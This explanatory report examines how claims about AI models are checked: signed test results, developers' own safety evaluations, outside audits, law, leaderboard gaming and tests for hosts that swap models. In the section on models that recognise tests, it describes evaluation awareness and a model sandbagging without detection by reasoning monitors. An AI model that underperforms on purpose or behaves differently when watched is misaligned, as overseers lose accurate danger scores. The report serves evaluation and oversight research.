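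Someone also has to read the measuring program, because its hash identifies it but doesn't show that it calculates accuracy correctly. Duddu and colleagues give the example of differential privacy, a training method that limits what a model can reveal about any one person. A chip can confirm that a differential privacy program ran, but if the program has a bug, the model may still leak personal data. Test programs for language models need similar scrutiny. Wan and colleagues note that seemingly minor details of a test can greatly affect the result.

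In Duddu and colleagues' design, a trusted organisation can certify which measuring programs may make which claims, though their prototype uses a fixed list. A single review by such an organisation could serve every hospital that relies on the program. The organisation can't help with the parts of a card that no program can calculate, such as ethical considerations, or with any danger test in a system card that depends on an expert's judgement.

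Fernhill could still mislead people through its choice of test set, even when everything else works. T might contain only clear X-rays from one modern scanner, and Finch might do much worse on the hospital's older equipment. Fernhill could also run many tests and publish the best result. Suppose Finch's true accuracy is 88 per cent, and Fernhill tests it on random sets of 500 X-rays. Finch has about a 1 in 50 chance of scoring 91 per cent or more on any one set. If Fernhill tries 50 sets, Finch has about a 64 per cent chance of scoring that high on at least one. The chip would sign that score because it is accurate for that set.

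The hospital can prevent this by insisting on a test set that an independent organisation has chosen. Duddu and colleagues suggest that such organisations sign certificates for good datasets. If the set is public, however, Fernhill can train Finch on the answers. Attestation could help here too, because any property someone can express in Python can become a signed claim. One program could confirm which data produced Finch, and another could count how many of the test X-rays were in that data. The hospital would then learn how much the training and test data overlap, and Fernhill wouldn't have to reveal its training data. None of the 13 companies in the transparency index adequately disclosed this overlap for their own models.

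The hardest condition to meet is physical control of the machine. In 2025, researchers with physical access to servers broke the protection of such chips, and Intel and AMD responded that it is not designed to withstand physical attacks. Chantasantitam and colleagues also exclude these attacks. Excluding them may be reasonable for a bank renting a server in a guarded data centre. It is much less reasonable for a model card, because the server may stand in Fernhill's own building, and Fernhill has a reason to falsify the result.

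Fernhill could run the test on a rented machine in someone else's data centre, where it would need an accomplice to tamper with the hardware. Renting seems practical for test scores, which took minutes or hours to measure in the experiments. Training on rented machines would be harder, because many large developers use their own computers. Alibaba, Amazon, Google, IBM, Meta and xAI either told Wan and colleagues or disclosed publicly that they had trained their main models on machines they owned.

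## Safety evaluations that developers report on their own models

The most important claims in a system card are harder to define than an accuracy figure for chest X-rays, which comes from a calculation that anyone can specify in advance. They concern what a model could help someone do, such as make a weapon or break into a power company's computers. Most developers of *frontier* models, the most capable ones, have set *capability thresholds*, levels of dangerous ability at which they promise stronger safeguards. The same company usually writes the threshold, designs and runs the test, and decides whether its model has reached the threshold.

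### One claim about weapons

On 9 November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2. They are the same underlying model, but Mythos has looser safeguards in biology and cybersecurity. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, quotes the main evidence from the system card for one safety claim, that the model has not reached a threshold called CB-2. The argument goes like this:

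1. A model reaches CB-2 if it could replace the rare expertise that a well-funded team would need to design and deploy a new chemical or biological weapon.
2. Anthropic gave people 16 hours to work through a research scenario with the model's help. One scenario concerned bacteriophages, which are viruses that infect bacteria, and the other concerned rare-earth elements. Each had 16 participants.
3. Graders marked the reports that came out of this. No report so far, with this model or an earlier one, has scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
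4. Anthropic concluded that the model is not yet at CB-2.

Other figures from the same exercise are less reassuring. The graders estimated that work done with Mythos would take 15 working days to reproduce without the model, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants, 27 said they couldn't have finished in time without Mythos. Anthropic's conclusion therefore depends on weighting feasibility more than speed, and on its observation that the model overrates small variations on existing work.

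Mowshowitz agrees with the conclusion but asks what score would have changed it. Without a stated cut-off, Anthropic could reach the same conclusion next year with a score of 4 or 5, and no reader could show that it had broken its own rule. Anthropic can also change the rule. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) includes a section on an updated threshold for new biological and chemical weapons.

| Part of the claim | What a reader can check | What the reader has to trust |
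|---|---|---|
| Threshold | Its wording, and whether it has changed | How Anthropic turns the wording into a yes or no |
| Test | The description of the task | The participants' skill and effort, and how well their tools worked |
| Score | Whether the figures fit the conclusion | The reports and the graders' marks |
| Conclusion | Whether other experts would draw it from the same figures | That Anthropic left out no contrary evidence |

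The teams reported significant problems with the products they used to access the model, which the model itself may not have caused. A weapons team with better software might have got further.

Anthropic also decided that the model had not crossed its threshold for automating AI research. Mowshowitz objects strongly, citing a report from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR had estimated a few days earlier that AI was speeding up research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as 3.

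Some of what readers take on trust later turns out to be wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic (2026) corrected its card for Claude Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that the company hadn't used for the published scores. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5 at first misstated which puzzles from the reasoning test ARC-AGI-1 the company had trained the model on, though the published scores came from a separate set that it hadn't used in training. OpenAI published its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) on 3 September and revised the model's scores on a health test 19 days later because it had set up the test incorrectly.

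The companies deserve credit for publishing these corrections. But in each case the company found or confirmed a mistake in its own records, which readers of the original card couldn't see.

### How an accurate score can mislead

A low score can mean that a model lacks an ability or that the tester didn't try hard enough to bring it out. Researchers call this effort *elicitation*. In 2024, Meta published CyberSecEval 2, a set of tests of whether language models could exploit security flaws in software. The best reported score on one group of tasks was 0.05 out of 1. Sergei Glazunov and Mark Brand of Google's Project Zero then gave GPT-4 Turbo a debugger, a way to run its own code and several attempts at each task. In *Project Naptime* (2024), they reported a score of 1.00 on the same group, and the best score on a harder group rose from 0.24 to 0.76. Both sets of figures were accurate, but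 the earlier ones would have badly misled someone deciding whether the models were dangerous.

Frontier developers now put much more work into elicitation, though they still have to choose when to stop. In an automated biology test for Mythos 5.1, the previous version of the model, Anthropic gave human specialists two to three hours. It gave the model two hours of tool use and a million tokens, which would cost a customer about $50, while a specialist's time would cost several hundred dollars. The effect of this difference on the score is unknown, but Anthropic could measure it by rerunning the test with ten times as many tokens.

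The treatment of refusals makes a difference too, because a model may know an answer and decline to give it. Suppose a model faces 100 questions about dangerous viruses, refuses 20 and gets 48 of the other 80 right. Its score could be any of these:

- 48 per cent, if a refusal counts as a wrong answer
- 60 per cent, if the tester leaves refusals out
- 68 per cent, if a refusal counts as a right answer

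SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, uses the middle method. OpenAI uses the last method for its own biology tests, to get a cautious upper limit. A reader who compared a 60 from one report with a 68 from another might think the second model was more dangerous, when the same answers could have produced both scores.

Sometimes the evaluation itself is faulty. SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real programming problems, and automated tests check a model's solution to each one. OpenAI released the set in 2024, after hired programmers screened the problems, and used it as evidence of how far its models could work on their own. In *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026), OpenAI described an audit of 138 problems that models often failed. At least 59.4 per cent of them, or about 82, had tests that rejected correct solutions, for instance by requiring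 a function name that was not in the problem description.

The audit found that about a sixth of the problems in the collection had tests that reject correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training and could reproduce the official solutions from memory. The first fault lowers the score and the second raises it, so nobody can correct for them by adding or subtracting a few points. OpenAI stopped reporting the score and advised other developers to do the same. In a test for dangerous capabilities, rejecting correct solutions is the worse fault because it makes a capable model look safe.

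Developers can stop models from memorising test questions by keeping them private, but then outsiders can't check the questions for faults. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's description of Bio-Probe, which tests whether a model can predict the results of biology experiments. It uses 21 unpublished results from seven academics. No model can have read them, but 21 is a small sample. If each result counted as one right-or-wrong question and a model got 70 per cent, the standard error would be √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 21) = 0.1, so the model's true accuracy could easily lie anywhere from 50 to 90 per cent. OpenAI calls the test exploratory, which seems right.

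### Models that recognise a test

Recent language models often recognise that they are being tested, which developers call *evaluation awareness*, and may behave differently as a result. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises the card for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released on 17 November 2026, and reports that the model showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra had.

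According to the news site Forkast, the testing group Apollo Research found evaluation awareness in 41.1 per cent of samples from GPT-6 Astra when the model was set to reason at length. Researchers usually detect this awareness by reading the model's *chain of thought*, the working that it writes out before answering. The true share may be higher, because researchers miss cases where the model recognises a test without writing this down.

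Recognising a test doesn't always change the result. OpenAI distinguishes between a model that only reasons about how it will be graded and one that acts on this reasoning in a way that undermines the test. Suppose a model would misbehave in 2 per cent of real situations but never does so when it suspects a test, and a developer tries 1,000 scenarios. If the model recognises 410 of them as tests, it will misbehave in about 12 of the other 590, and the rate on the card will be 1.2 per cent. If it recognises 950, it will misbehave in about one of the other 50, and the rate will be 0.1 per cent, even though the model is equally dangerous in both cases.

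A model could also hide an ability by doing badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to sandbag, it did so without being caught by the programs that monitor its reasoning. The experiment shows that the model can sandbag undetected but isn't evidence that it does so by choice. A clean report from those monitors therefore provides little reassurance about the danger scores. Mowshowitz was worried enough about this to doubt GPT-6.2's biology results, which had slipped slightly on one group of tests.

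Anthropic lists among the limitations of its own risk assessment that models may recognise evaluations more often than it believes. Testers can respond by building scenarios out of real work, as OpenAI did when it simulated more than 54,000 of its own staff's coding tasks and found about half as many serious flags for GPT-6 Astra as for the model before it. They can also change one detail of a scenario at a time to see which details affect the model's behaviour, as the UK's AI Security Institute has done with a Claude model. Neither method establishes that the model did not recognise the test.

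### Four levels of outside checking

The least thorough check an outsider can make is *reading the report*. A careful reader may still notice that the conclusion goes further than the figures support. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry group whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) describes two more thorough versions of this check. In a methodology review, experts ask whether a test measures the right thing, such as whether questions about germs measure the ability to make a weapon or only a general knowledge of microbiology. The Forum notes that this kind of review can't catch mistakes in how the developer ran the test. In a holistic review, experts follow the whole argument from the results to the decision to release.

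Outsiders can catch such mistakes by repeating the tests through the public interface, if the developer has published the questions and the scoring. A multiple-choice test requires only an account and some money. An exercise like the one for CB-2 costs far more. If all 32 participants worked the full 16 hours, they put in 512 hours in total. At $200 an hour, a plausible rate for specialists, their time would cost about $100,000, not including the graders' pay. The public version of a model also has its safeguards switched on, so an outsider may measure only how often it refuses.

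*Testing with the safeguards off* requires the developer's cooperation. For SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), OpenAI provided several versions of the model. Some had all the safeguards that customers would encounter. One lacked only the *classifiers*, separate programs that detect and block dangerous requests. Another, which OpenAI never released, had no biological safeguards.

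In one test, SecureBio asked the model to help get past the screening that DNA suppliers use to spot orders for dangerous sequences. The versions with full safeguards refused every time. The version without classifiers refused only 2.1 per cent of the requests, whereas earlier models had refused all of them in the same test. The model's own training to refuse had evidently weakened, and nearly all the refusals now depended on the classifiers. This is a weakness because attackers sometimes get round classifiers, and a developer may switch them off for trusted customers. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request even without classifiers.

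A tester with an ordinary account would have seen only refusals and found nothing wrong. SecureBio could also measure the underlying ability. The version without biological safeguards scored 69.8 per cent on the same test, slightly below GPT-6 Astra's 72.8 per cent. SecureBio couldn't confirm from its own tests that customers later received the version OpenAI had repaired.

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, compared the access that eight companies gave outside testers to models released in 2025.

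| Company and model | Most access given | Longest test period | Could testers publish? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | No safety training or filters | 2 to 3 weeks | With approval, for tests before release |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Filters off | 3 to 5 weeks | Google's staff wrote the reports |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Early versions of the model | Not given | After company review |
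| xAI, Grok 4 | No safety training or filters | More than 5 weeks | After company review |
| Z.ai, GLM-4.6 | No safety training or filters | Not given | Yes, after release |
| Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba | No outside tests mentioned | | |

Several of these entries come from the companies' own survey answers, so the table is partly based on what companies say about themselves. xAI does well in the table, but it didn't name its testers, so nobody can ask them whether its answers are right. Google didn't name its testers either. OpenAI named nine, including METR, Apollo Research and the British and American governments' testing institutes.

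*Access to internal records* is the deepest level. A tester with the model alone can't find out whether the developer ran ten tests and reported the six best, or whether a manager overruled the safety team. In Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, the proposed remedy is an audit of the whole company, in which auditors could examine training processes, the allocation of computing power and the minutes of decisions, and could interview staff. The paper sorts audits into four AI Assurance Levels, or AALs:

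- AAL-1 corresponds to the best of current practice. Auditors depend heavily on what the company tells them and can speak mainly about one system.
- At AAL-2, they see more private information, take less on trust and look at risks across the company.
- AAL-3 and AAL-4 go further, and at AAL-4 auditors could rule out any serious deception by the company.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 for all frontier developers and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading ones. They consider the top two levels impossible for now, for technical and organisational reasons. This means no one can currently give the public an assurance about a frontier model that would be reliable even if its developer were determined to lie.

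Outside testing is also patchy. For Mythos 5.1, Anthropic reported that its assessment of the model's ability to do AI research was consistent with METR's test findings. It disclosed no comparable outside assessment of the chemical and biological claim, although that claim depended on the judgement of a few experts.

### What the law requires

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments with each new frontier model, including the results and the extent to which outside evaluators took part. A developer that used no outside evaluators can comply by saying so. The state can punish false statements, but the law doesn't require anyone to repeat the developer's tests.

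New York's RAISE Act also leaves developers to run the tests. From 1 January 2027, it will require large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. It also sets up an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

The EU's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce serious risks. A voluntary code of practice describes one way to do this. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute, companies that sign the code must have qualified, independent outsiders assess their models. They must give these evaluators enough time and computing power, the results of earlier tests, and a version of the model with as few safeguards as possible. The companies may not store or study the evaluators' questions without permission, which stops them from training their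 next models on those questions.

A company can skip the outside assessment if its model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if it can't find suitable evaluators after reasonable efforts. The Frontier Model Forum writes that few organisations can do this work, so the second exception could cover many cases. The European Commission can also evaluate a model itself, a check on contents that neither American state has.

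Three proposals in the US Congress would introduce something similar. *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026), an article in the newsletter Transformer, reports that each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and allow the government to block dangerous models. None had become law by 4 December 2026, and none would override stronger state laws.

| Proposal | What it would add |
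|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Lori Trahan) | Evaluations and a power to block models, but no binding federal safety standards |
| MONITOR Act (Adam Schiff) | Government approval before a developer releases an advanced model |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, and liability for unintended harm that models do to third parties |

The SAFE AI Act comes closest to the audits that Brundage and colleagues want, because an evaluator who works inside a company can see more than its finished models. Most of the act's measures would take 18 months to start. Schiff's MONITOR Act would give developers much more reason to test gently, because a bad score could stop a release, whereas today it leads to some extra safeguards and some embarrassment. Approval based on the developer's own figures would be a weak safeguard, and the bill's value would depend heavily on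 the quality of the government's evaluations.

### Secrecy, security and speed

Developers have reasonable objections to letting outsiders repeat their tests. The Frontier Model Forum points out that repeating tests in full takes a lot of time and computing power. An exact repetition may also reveal the developer's methods or need equipment that the developer can't safely share. And since a model can answer the same question differently each time, even an honest repetition won't match the original results exactly. The Forum's members would rather choose the depth and timing of outside tests case by case, and often have outsiders repeat only the tests whose results are surprising or close to a threshold.

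Brundage and colleagues reply that companies in other industries already show secrets to financial auditors, possible buyers and product-testing laboratories under strict contracts. A developer could let a few members of an audit team read the most sensitive material on its own premises. The auditors could then publish a shortened report and give the full version to the company's board and, in some cases, to regulators. Both sides have a stake in the outcome, since the Forum represents the companies that auditors would inspect, and several of the paper's 48 authors work for organisations that test models. Still, bank auditors read confidential accounts every day, so the secrecy problem is manageable at least in part.

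Security is the harder objection. Under OpenAI's rules, a model is "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended critical systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. GPT-6 Astra was OpenAI's first released model at that level. A version without safeguards would be very valuable to a thief, and a small non-profit probably can't guard it as well as OpenAI can.

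Testing carries some danger. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and evaluation after an incident involving Hugging Face exposed weaknesses in them. Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about how models behaved during cybersecurity tests. Testers can limit this danger by working on the developer's machines, so that the model stays on the developer's premises. Developers can also give testing partners a list of recommended security controls for high-risk work, as OpenAI has done.

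SecureBio's dates suggest that an outside test needn't delay a release much. SecureBio got access to GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October and sent its first findings on 30 October. OpenAI supplied new versions on 6 November, received the final report on 13 November and released the model on 17 November. The assessment took 18 days, and SecureBio found the weakness in the model's refusals in the first four.

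The same dates show how little time testers get. SecureBio had a week with the repaired versions. Auditing a company's records and decisions would take far longer, and developers release new models every few months. Brundage and colleagues therefore suggest regular audits of things that change slowly, such as how a company makes safety decisions, and automatic monitoring of the models. They also want every finding to include the conditions under which it holds and to expire when those conditions change.

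### Who chooses and pays the assessor

Even a well-run outside test can favour the developer if the developer picks the tester, because it can choose an organisation it expects to be lenient and drop one that isn't. The Future of Life Institute notes that Google DeepMind paid its testers for their time and had its own experts rate the severity of what they found. OpenAI had the final say over which parts of its testers' reports went into its system cards. Readers can't tell whether either company suppressed anything.

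A trial of pollution audits gives some idea of how large the effect can be. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. Esther Duflo and colleagues ran the two-year trial, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen group of factories, they assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and had other engineers repeat some of the measurements. These auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less.

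AI testers may well be more scrupulous than pollution auditors in Gujarat, and many have a public reputation to protect. Unlike those auditors, though, they often depend on the developer for access to its models. METR, for example, has said that it takes no payment from developers for its evaluations, although it has accepted free use of their models. A tester that published a harsh report might lose early access to the next model, and would then have little to offer. Paying testers from a central fund wouldn't solve this unless the developer also lost the power to choose who gets access.

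Brundage and colleagues propose that auditors disclose their financial ties to developers and work under standard terms, so that a company couldn't shop around for a lenient auditor. People moving between a developer and an auditor would face a waiting period. The paper also calls for urgent work on other ways of paying auditors, and for a body to supervise them, modelled on the one that oversees the auditors of listed companies in the United States. That body could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would approve its standards.

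The EU code sets some conditions for access, but the company still selects the evaluator. Companies can't choose the evaluator or control access when the law gives government testers a right of access, as it now does for the European Commission. In the United States, government testers' access to unreleased models still depends on agreements with the companies.

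## Whether the model tested or sold is the model named

SecureBio couldn't confirm that customers received the version of GPT-6.2 Astra that OpenAI had repaired. The same doubt applies to every test score, because a score is for one set of model files run in one way, and readers see only a name. A developer can give several versions the same name, and a company that sells access to a model can run a different model from the one it names.

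### Llama 4 Maverick

LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena, now Arena) is a website that ranks language models by public vote. A visitor types a question, reads answers from two unnamed models and picks the better one. The site converts the votes into ratings similar to chess ratings.

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick and advertised an LMArena rating of 1417, second only to Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025) reports that researchers then noticed in Meta's fine print that the rating belonged to an "experimental chat version", which Meta had optimised for conversation and hadn't released.

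LMArena published more than 2,000 of the experimental version's contests. According to The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025), the experimental version's answers were longer and more heavily formatted, with frequent emoticons. When LMArena adjusted for style, that version fell from second place to fifth. The downloadable version ranked 32nd on 12 April, although neighbouring models often differed only marginally.

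LMArena said that Meta should have made the customisation clearer, but Meta hadn't explicitly broken its rules. Mark Zuckerberg later said on a podcast that it had been "relatively easy" to tune a version that could reach the top (quoted in Willison, 2025). Meta's announcement and the leaderboard gave the same name and number, so only a test of the released model revealed the difference in rank.

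### Picking the best of 27 versions

Meta also privately tested 27 unnamed models on the main leaderboard before releasing Llama 4, and Google tested ten between January and March, according to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025). Developers could enter several versions and publish only the score of the one they released.

As with Fernhill's repeated X-ray tests, publishing only the highest score exaggerates a model's quality. Suppose a developer enters 27 identical copies of a model, and their ratings vary by chance with a standard deviation of 10 points. On average, the highest rating will be about 20 points above the model's true rating.

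Singh and colleagues tried this with two identical copies of a small model, which scored 1052 and 1069. Four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

Arena replied that the gap between the identical copies was ordinary noise because their margins of error overlapped. That is true, but a developer who can hide the lower score benefits from that noise. Arena's objection to the paper's simulation was stronger, because the results depended on a spread of scores that the researchers chose. The paper also describes the simulated gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from 10 versions in one place and about 50 points from 20 in another. Arena estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 private tests and 3,000 votes, and said it shrinks as new votes arrive.

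The two sides also disagreed about access to data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI each received about a fifth of the site's data, while 83 open-weight models (models that anyone can download) received 29.7 per cent between them. When the researchers raised the share of Arena data in a model's fine-tuning from zero to 70 per cent, its win rate on a related test, ArenaHard, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 per cent. Arena pointed out that ArenaHard uses 500 fixed questions and an AI judge, so this gain might not carry over to human votes. Many of the researchers worked for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, as they acknowledge in the paper.

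Singh and colleagues wanted Arena to publish every score, including those of private versions. Arena hasn't agreed to this, and developers may still test several versions privately under its current rules, set out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. A model tested this way keeps a "preliminary" score until enough people have voted on it after its release. A developer that offers a model on the site before its general release must confirm in writing that the version on the site is identical to the released one, and Arena will remove the model if it finds that they differ.

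The written confirmation is another declaration, and the rules don't explain how Arena would detect a false one. The new votes are more useful, as long as they come from the publicly available version.

### Buying access to a model by name

Few people can run a large model themselves. Many pay a host, a company that runs the model on its own machines and provides an API, through which customers' programs send requests and receive answers over the internet. Several hosts may sell access to the same open-weight model, and each could cut costs by substituting a smaller model or by *quantising* the right one, which means storing its numbers less precisely. Going from 16 bits per number to 4 reduces the memory needed by three-quarters but can make the answers slightly worse.

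*Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) investigated "shadow APIs", unofficial services that claim to resell access to models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5. The researchers found 17 of them in use across 187 academic papers. They examined three closely and found evidence that some of the models offered were falsely named. A paper that reports GPT-5's behaviour may therefore describe some other model.

### Comparing samples of answers

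A customer can't see a host's machines but can collect its answers. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, developed a statistical test that compares them with answers from the published model. With invented results, it goes like this:

1. The checker writes 25 prompts, such as unfinished sentences from Wikipedia. She gets 10 answers to each from the host and 10 from her own copy of the model, using the same settings. That makes 250 answers from each source.
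2. She compares pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same word (strictly, the same token). "The bridge flooded on Monday" and "The bridge closed on Monday" match in four positions.
3. She averages these counts. Two answers from her own copy match in 12 positions on average, two from the host in 14, and one from each source in 11.
4. She computes a distance, 12 + 14 − (2 × 11) = 4. If both sources ran the same model, the distance would be close to zero.
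5. To find out whether 4 is large, she pools the 500 answers, divides them at random into two new groups with 10 answers to each prompt, and computes the distance again. She does this 1,000 times. If only six random divisions give a distance of 4 or more, the chance of such a result from an honest host is about 0.6 per cent, and she flags the host.

The distance estimates the *maximum mean discrepancy*. With samples of this size and a 5 per cent rate of false alarms, the test detected a typical quantised or watermarked model 77.4 per cent of the time. It was much worse at distinguishing a model stored at 16 bits from the same model at 32, but many users would accept either.

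Gao and colleagues then tested 31 services from nine hosts that sold versions of Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. They accepted both 16-bit and 32-bit versions as honest and set a stricter 1 per cent limit on false alarms. They flagged 11 services, whereas chance alone should have produced fewer than one. Perplexity failed every test, and its version of one small Llama model differed from Meta's about as much as GPT-3.5 Turbo did. Each audit cost less than a dollar in host fees.

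A failed test doesn't show why the answers differ. Perplexity's answers were less varied than they should have been, which a changed setting could explain. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, which passed every test. The paper discloses this connection and says that no host saw the results before publication.

The same method can detect changes in a model over time. A customer of a closed model such as Claude has no copy of the model, but she can save 250 answers today and compare them with 250 new ones next month.

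### Hosts that try to avoid detection

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when a host substitutes a different model for only some requests. When an 8-bit version produced 20 per cent of the answers, the comparison test flagged the host no more often than it would flag an honest one.

Other simple checks did no better. Programs trained to recognise a model's writing style were right only about half the time when distinguishing quantised models from the originals, the same as guessing. Asking a model for its name fails because a host can instruct it to give another. Quantisation barely changes exam scores. One Llama model scored 78.2 per cent on the multiple-choice exam MMLU at full precision and 77.8 per cent at 8 bits. A host could also recognise well-known exam questions and send only those to the genuine model.

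Newer tests are designed to detect partial substitution. *API-TAIL* (2026) runs the published model on each returned answer to calculate how likely that model was to write it. The method has to allow for undisclosed differences in settings such as *temperature*, which controls how random the answers are. In *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026), a test flagged a completely different model 78 per cent of the time and a small change in temperature only 8 per cent of the time. But it also flagged the right model 61 per cent of the time when the host had changed how much reasoning the model did before answering. Some customers would want to know about that change too, since a host can save money by reducing the reasoning.

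### Moonshot's test of its own hosts

The Chinese company Moonshot AI publishes the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of its Kimi K2 models, and many hosts therefore offer the models. After users complained of uneven quality, Moonshot began publishing comparisons of the hosts. Its *K2 Vendor Verifier* sends 4,000 requests to each host and to Moonshot's own service. Many of the requests should lead the model to make a *tool call*, a structured instruction to another program, such as a search engine.

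Moonshot measures how closely the host's model agrees with Moonshot's about when to make a tool call, and what share of calls are in a valid format. Because the model's answers vary at random, Moonshot tested its own service several times, found an average agreement of 84 per cent and set the pass mark at 80 per cent. The table shows some results for one version of K2 in November 2025.

| Host | Agreement on when to call a tool | Calls in a valid format |
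|---|---|---|
| Fireworks | At least 80% | 100% |
| Together | At least 80% | 72.0% |
| Groq | 69.5% | 100% |
| Nebius | 50.6% | 84.5% |

Ten of the 12 outside companies reached the pass mark. A poor result didn't necessarily mean that a host had swapped the model. In vLLM's *Chasing 100% Accuracy*, an engineer describes running Moonshot's published files on vLLM, a free program that many hosts use. The model produced 218 valid tool calls in this setup, compared with 1,286 on Moonshot's service.

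The engineer found three faults. The software left out the marker for the start of the model's turn to answer, turned empty messages into stray computer code, and rejected calls whose labels were in a slightly unusual format. Moonshot corrected its published files, and the number of valid calls rose to about 1,000. Most of the remaining errors were calls to tools that the user hadn't offered. Moonshot's own service prevents these with an extra program, the Enforcer, which vLLM lacked.

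The name "Kimi K2" covered both the downloadable files and Moonshot's own service, which included additional software. An honest host could therefore run exactly the published model and still do worse than Moonshot, which competes with the other hosts and used its own service as the standard.

Moonshot AI has since widened the test. Its *Rebuilding the "Chain of Trust"* attributes many of the strange scores to hosts or testers using the wrong settings. The new version checks the settings first, then tests images, long answers, tool calls and programming. A full run takes about 15 hours on two servers with eight graphics chips each, or 240 chip-hours. At an assumed $2 per chip-hour, testing one host would cost $480.

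### Why honest machines give different answers

The obvious way to check whether a host is running the model it names is to send the same prompt to the host and to a trusted copy of that model, with randomness turned off, and compare the answers. Cai and colleagues tried this with 100 prompts and several hosts, and the answers never matched exactly.

Rounding can make the same model give different answers to the same prompt. If a computer keeps only three significant digits, the result of adding 1,000, 4 and 4 depends on the order. Starting with 1,000 + 4, it rounds the result to 1,000, and adding the second 4 gives 1,000 again. Adding the two 4s first gives 1,000 + 8, which it rounds to 1,010. Graphics chips add numbers in different orders depending on the chip, the software and how many other customers' requests they are handling. When two words are almost equally likely, a tiny difference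 can change which one the model picks, and every later word may then change too. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which one model answered the same prompt 1,000 times with no deliberate randomness and produced 80 different answers.

A hash of the calculations would be useless here because the slightest rounding difference changes it completely. The checker needs a record that allows for small differences.

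### A compact record of the calculation

Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, have the host keep such a record:

1. Before choosing each word, a language model produces a long list of internal numbers, 4,096 of them in a small Llama model. Once every 32 tokens, the host picks out the 128 largest and notes their positions.
2. It finds a polynomial, a mathematical curve, that passes through all 128 points. Storing the curve takes 258 bytes, whereas the full lists for 32 tokens would take 262,000.
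3. The checker feeds the prompt and the finished answer into her own copy of the model and finds the 128 largest numbers at the same places.
4. She compares them with the host's record and accepts the answer if the differences are below set thresholds.

The checker's computer can process all the words of an answer at once instead of generating them one by one. This is often three to five times as fast, according to Karvonen and colleagues. Rechecking one answer in 100 would then take about 0.2 to 0.3 per cent of the computation that the host used for all the answers.

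The method uses the largest numbers because rounding affects them least. A computer stores each number as leading digits and a power of two, much as 3.21 × 10⁵ has leading digits and a power of ten. Across 2,000 answers, the powers of the 128 largest numbers matched exactly 99.5 per cent of the time. The checker's thresholds are looser, allowing up to 38 mismatched powers out of 128 and, where the powers match, small average differences in the leading digits.

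In the researchers' experiments, these thresholds detected every change of model, prompt or precision and never rejected an honest answer, even when the host and checker used different chips. However, Karvonen and colleagues report that a single set of thresholds for all models fails to detect small changes such as quantisation.

They also identify a more basic gap. The record proves that the named model processed the answer, but not that it wrote it. A host could write the answer with a cheap model, run the expensive one over the finished text once, and submit a perfect record. Since that single pass costs much less than having the expensive model write the answer, the fraud could still be profitable.

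### Sharing the random numbers

Karvonen and colleagues propose Token-DiFR, which closes this gap by checking the choice of words. A language model gives every possible next word a score. The software adds a random number to each score and picks the word with the highest total. These random numbers come from a starting number called a *seed*, so a checker who knows the seed can reproduce them.

Suppose the checker's totals are 5.51 for "grey", 5.50 for "overcast" and 2.50 for "green". Her copy of the model would output "grey". If the host's answer has "overcast" instead, the gap is only 0.01, which rounding could easily explain. If it has "green", the gap is 3.01, and something is probably wrong. In the experiments, more than 98 per cent of the tokens matched exactly. The checker averages the gaps over hundreds of tokens, and with 300 tokens the method could distinguish a 4-bit model from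 the original almost perfectly.

To set the threshold, the checker runs the correct model on trusted machines. In an invented example, honest batches have an average gap of 0.010 with a standard deviation of 0.002, so a threshold of 0.016 would wrongly flag about one honest batch in 740. If hosts may also use another type of chip, whose honest average is 0.014, the threshold has to rise to 0.020, and a host that makes a small change and averages 0.018 will pass. Karvonen and colleagues saw this effect with one Qwen model, where allowing two types of chip made it difficult to detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

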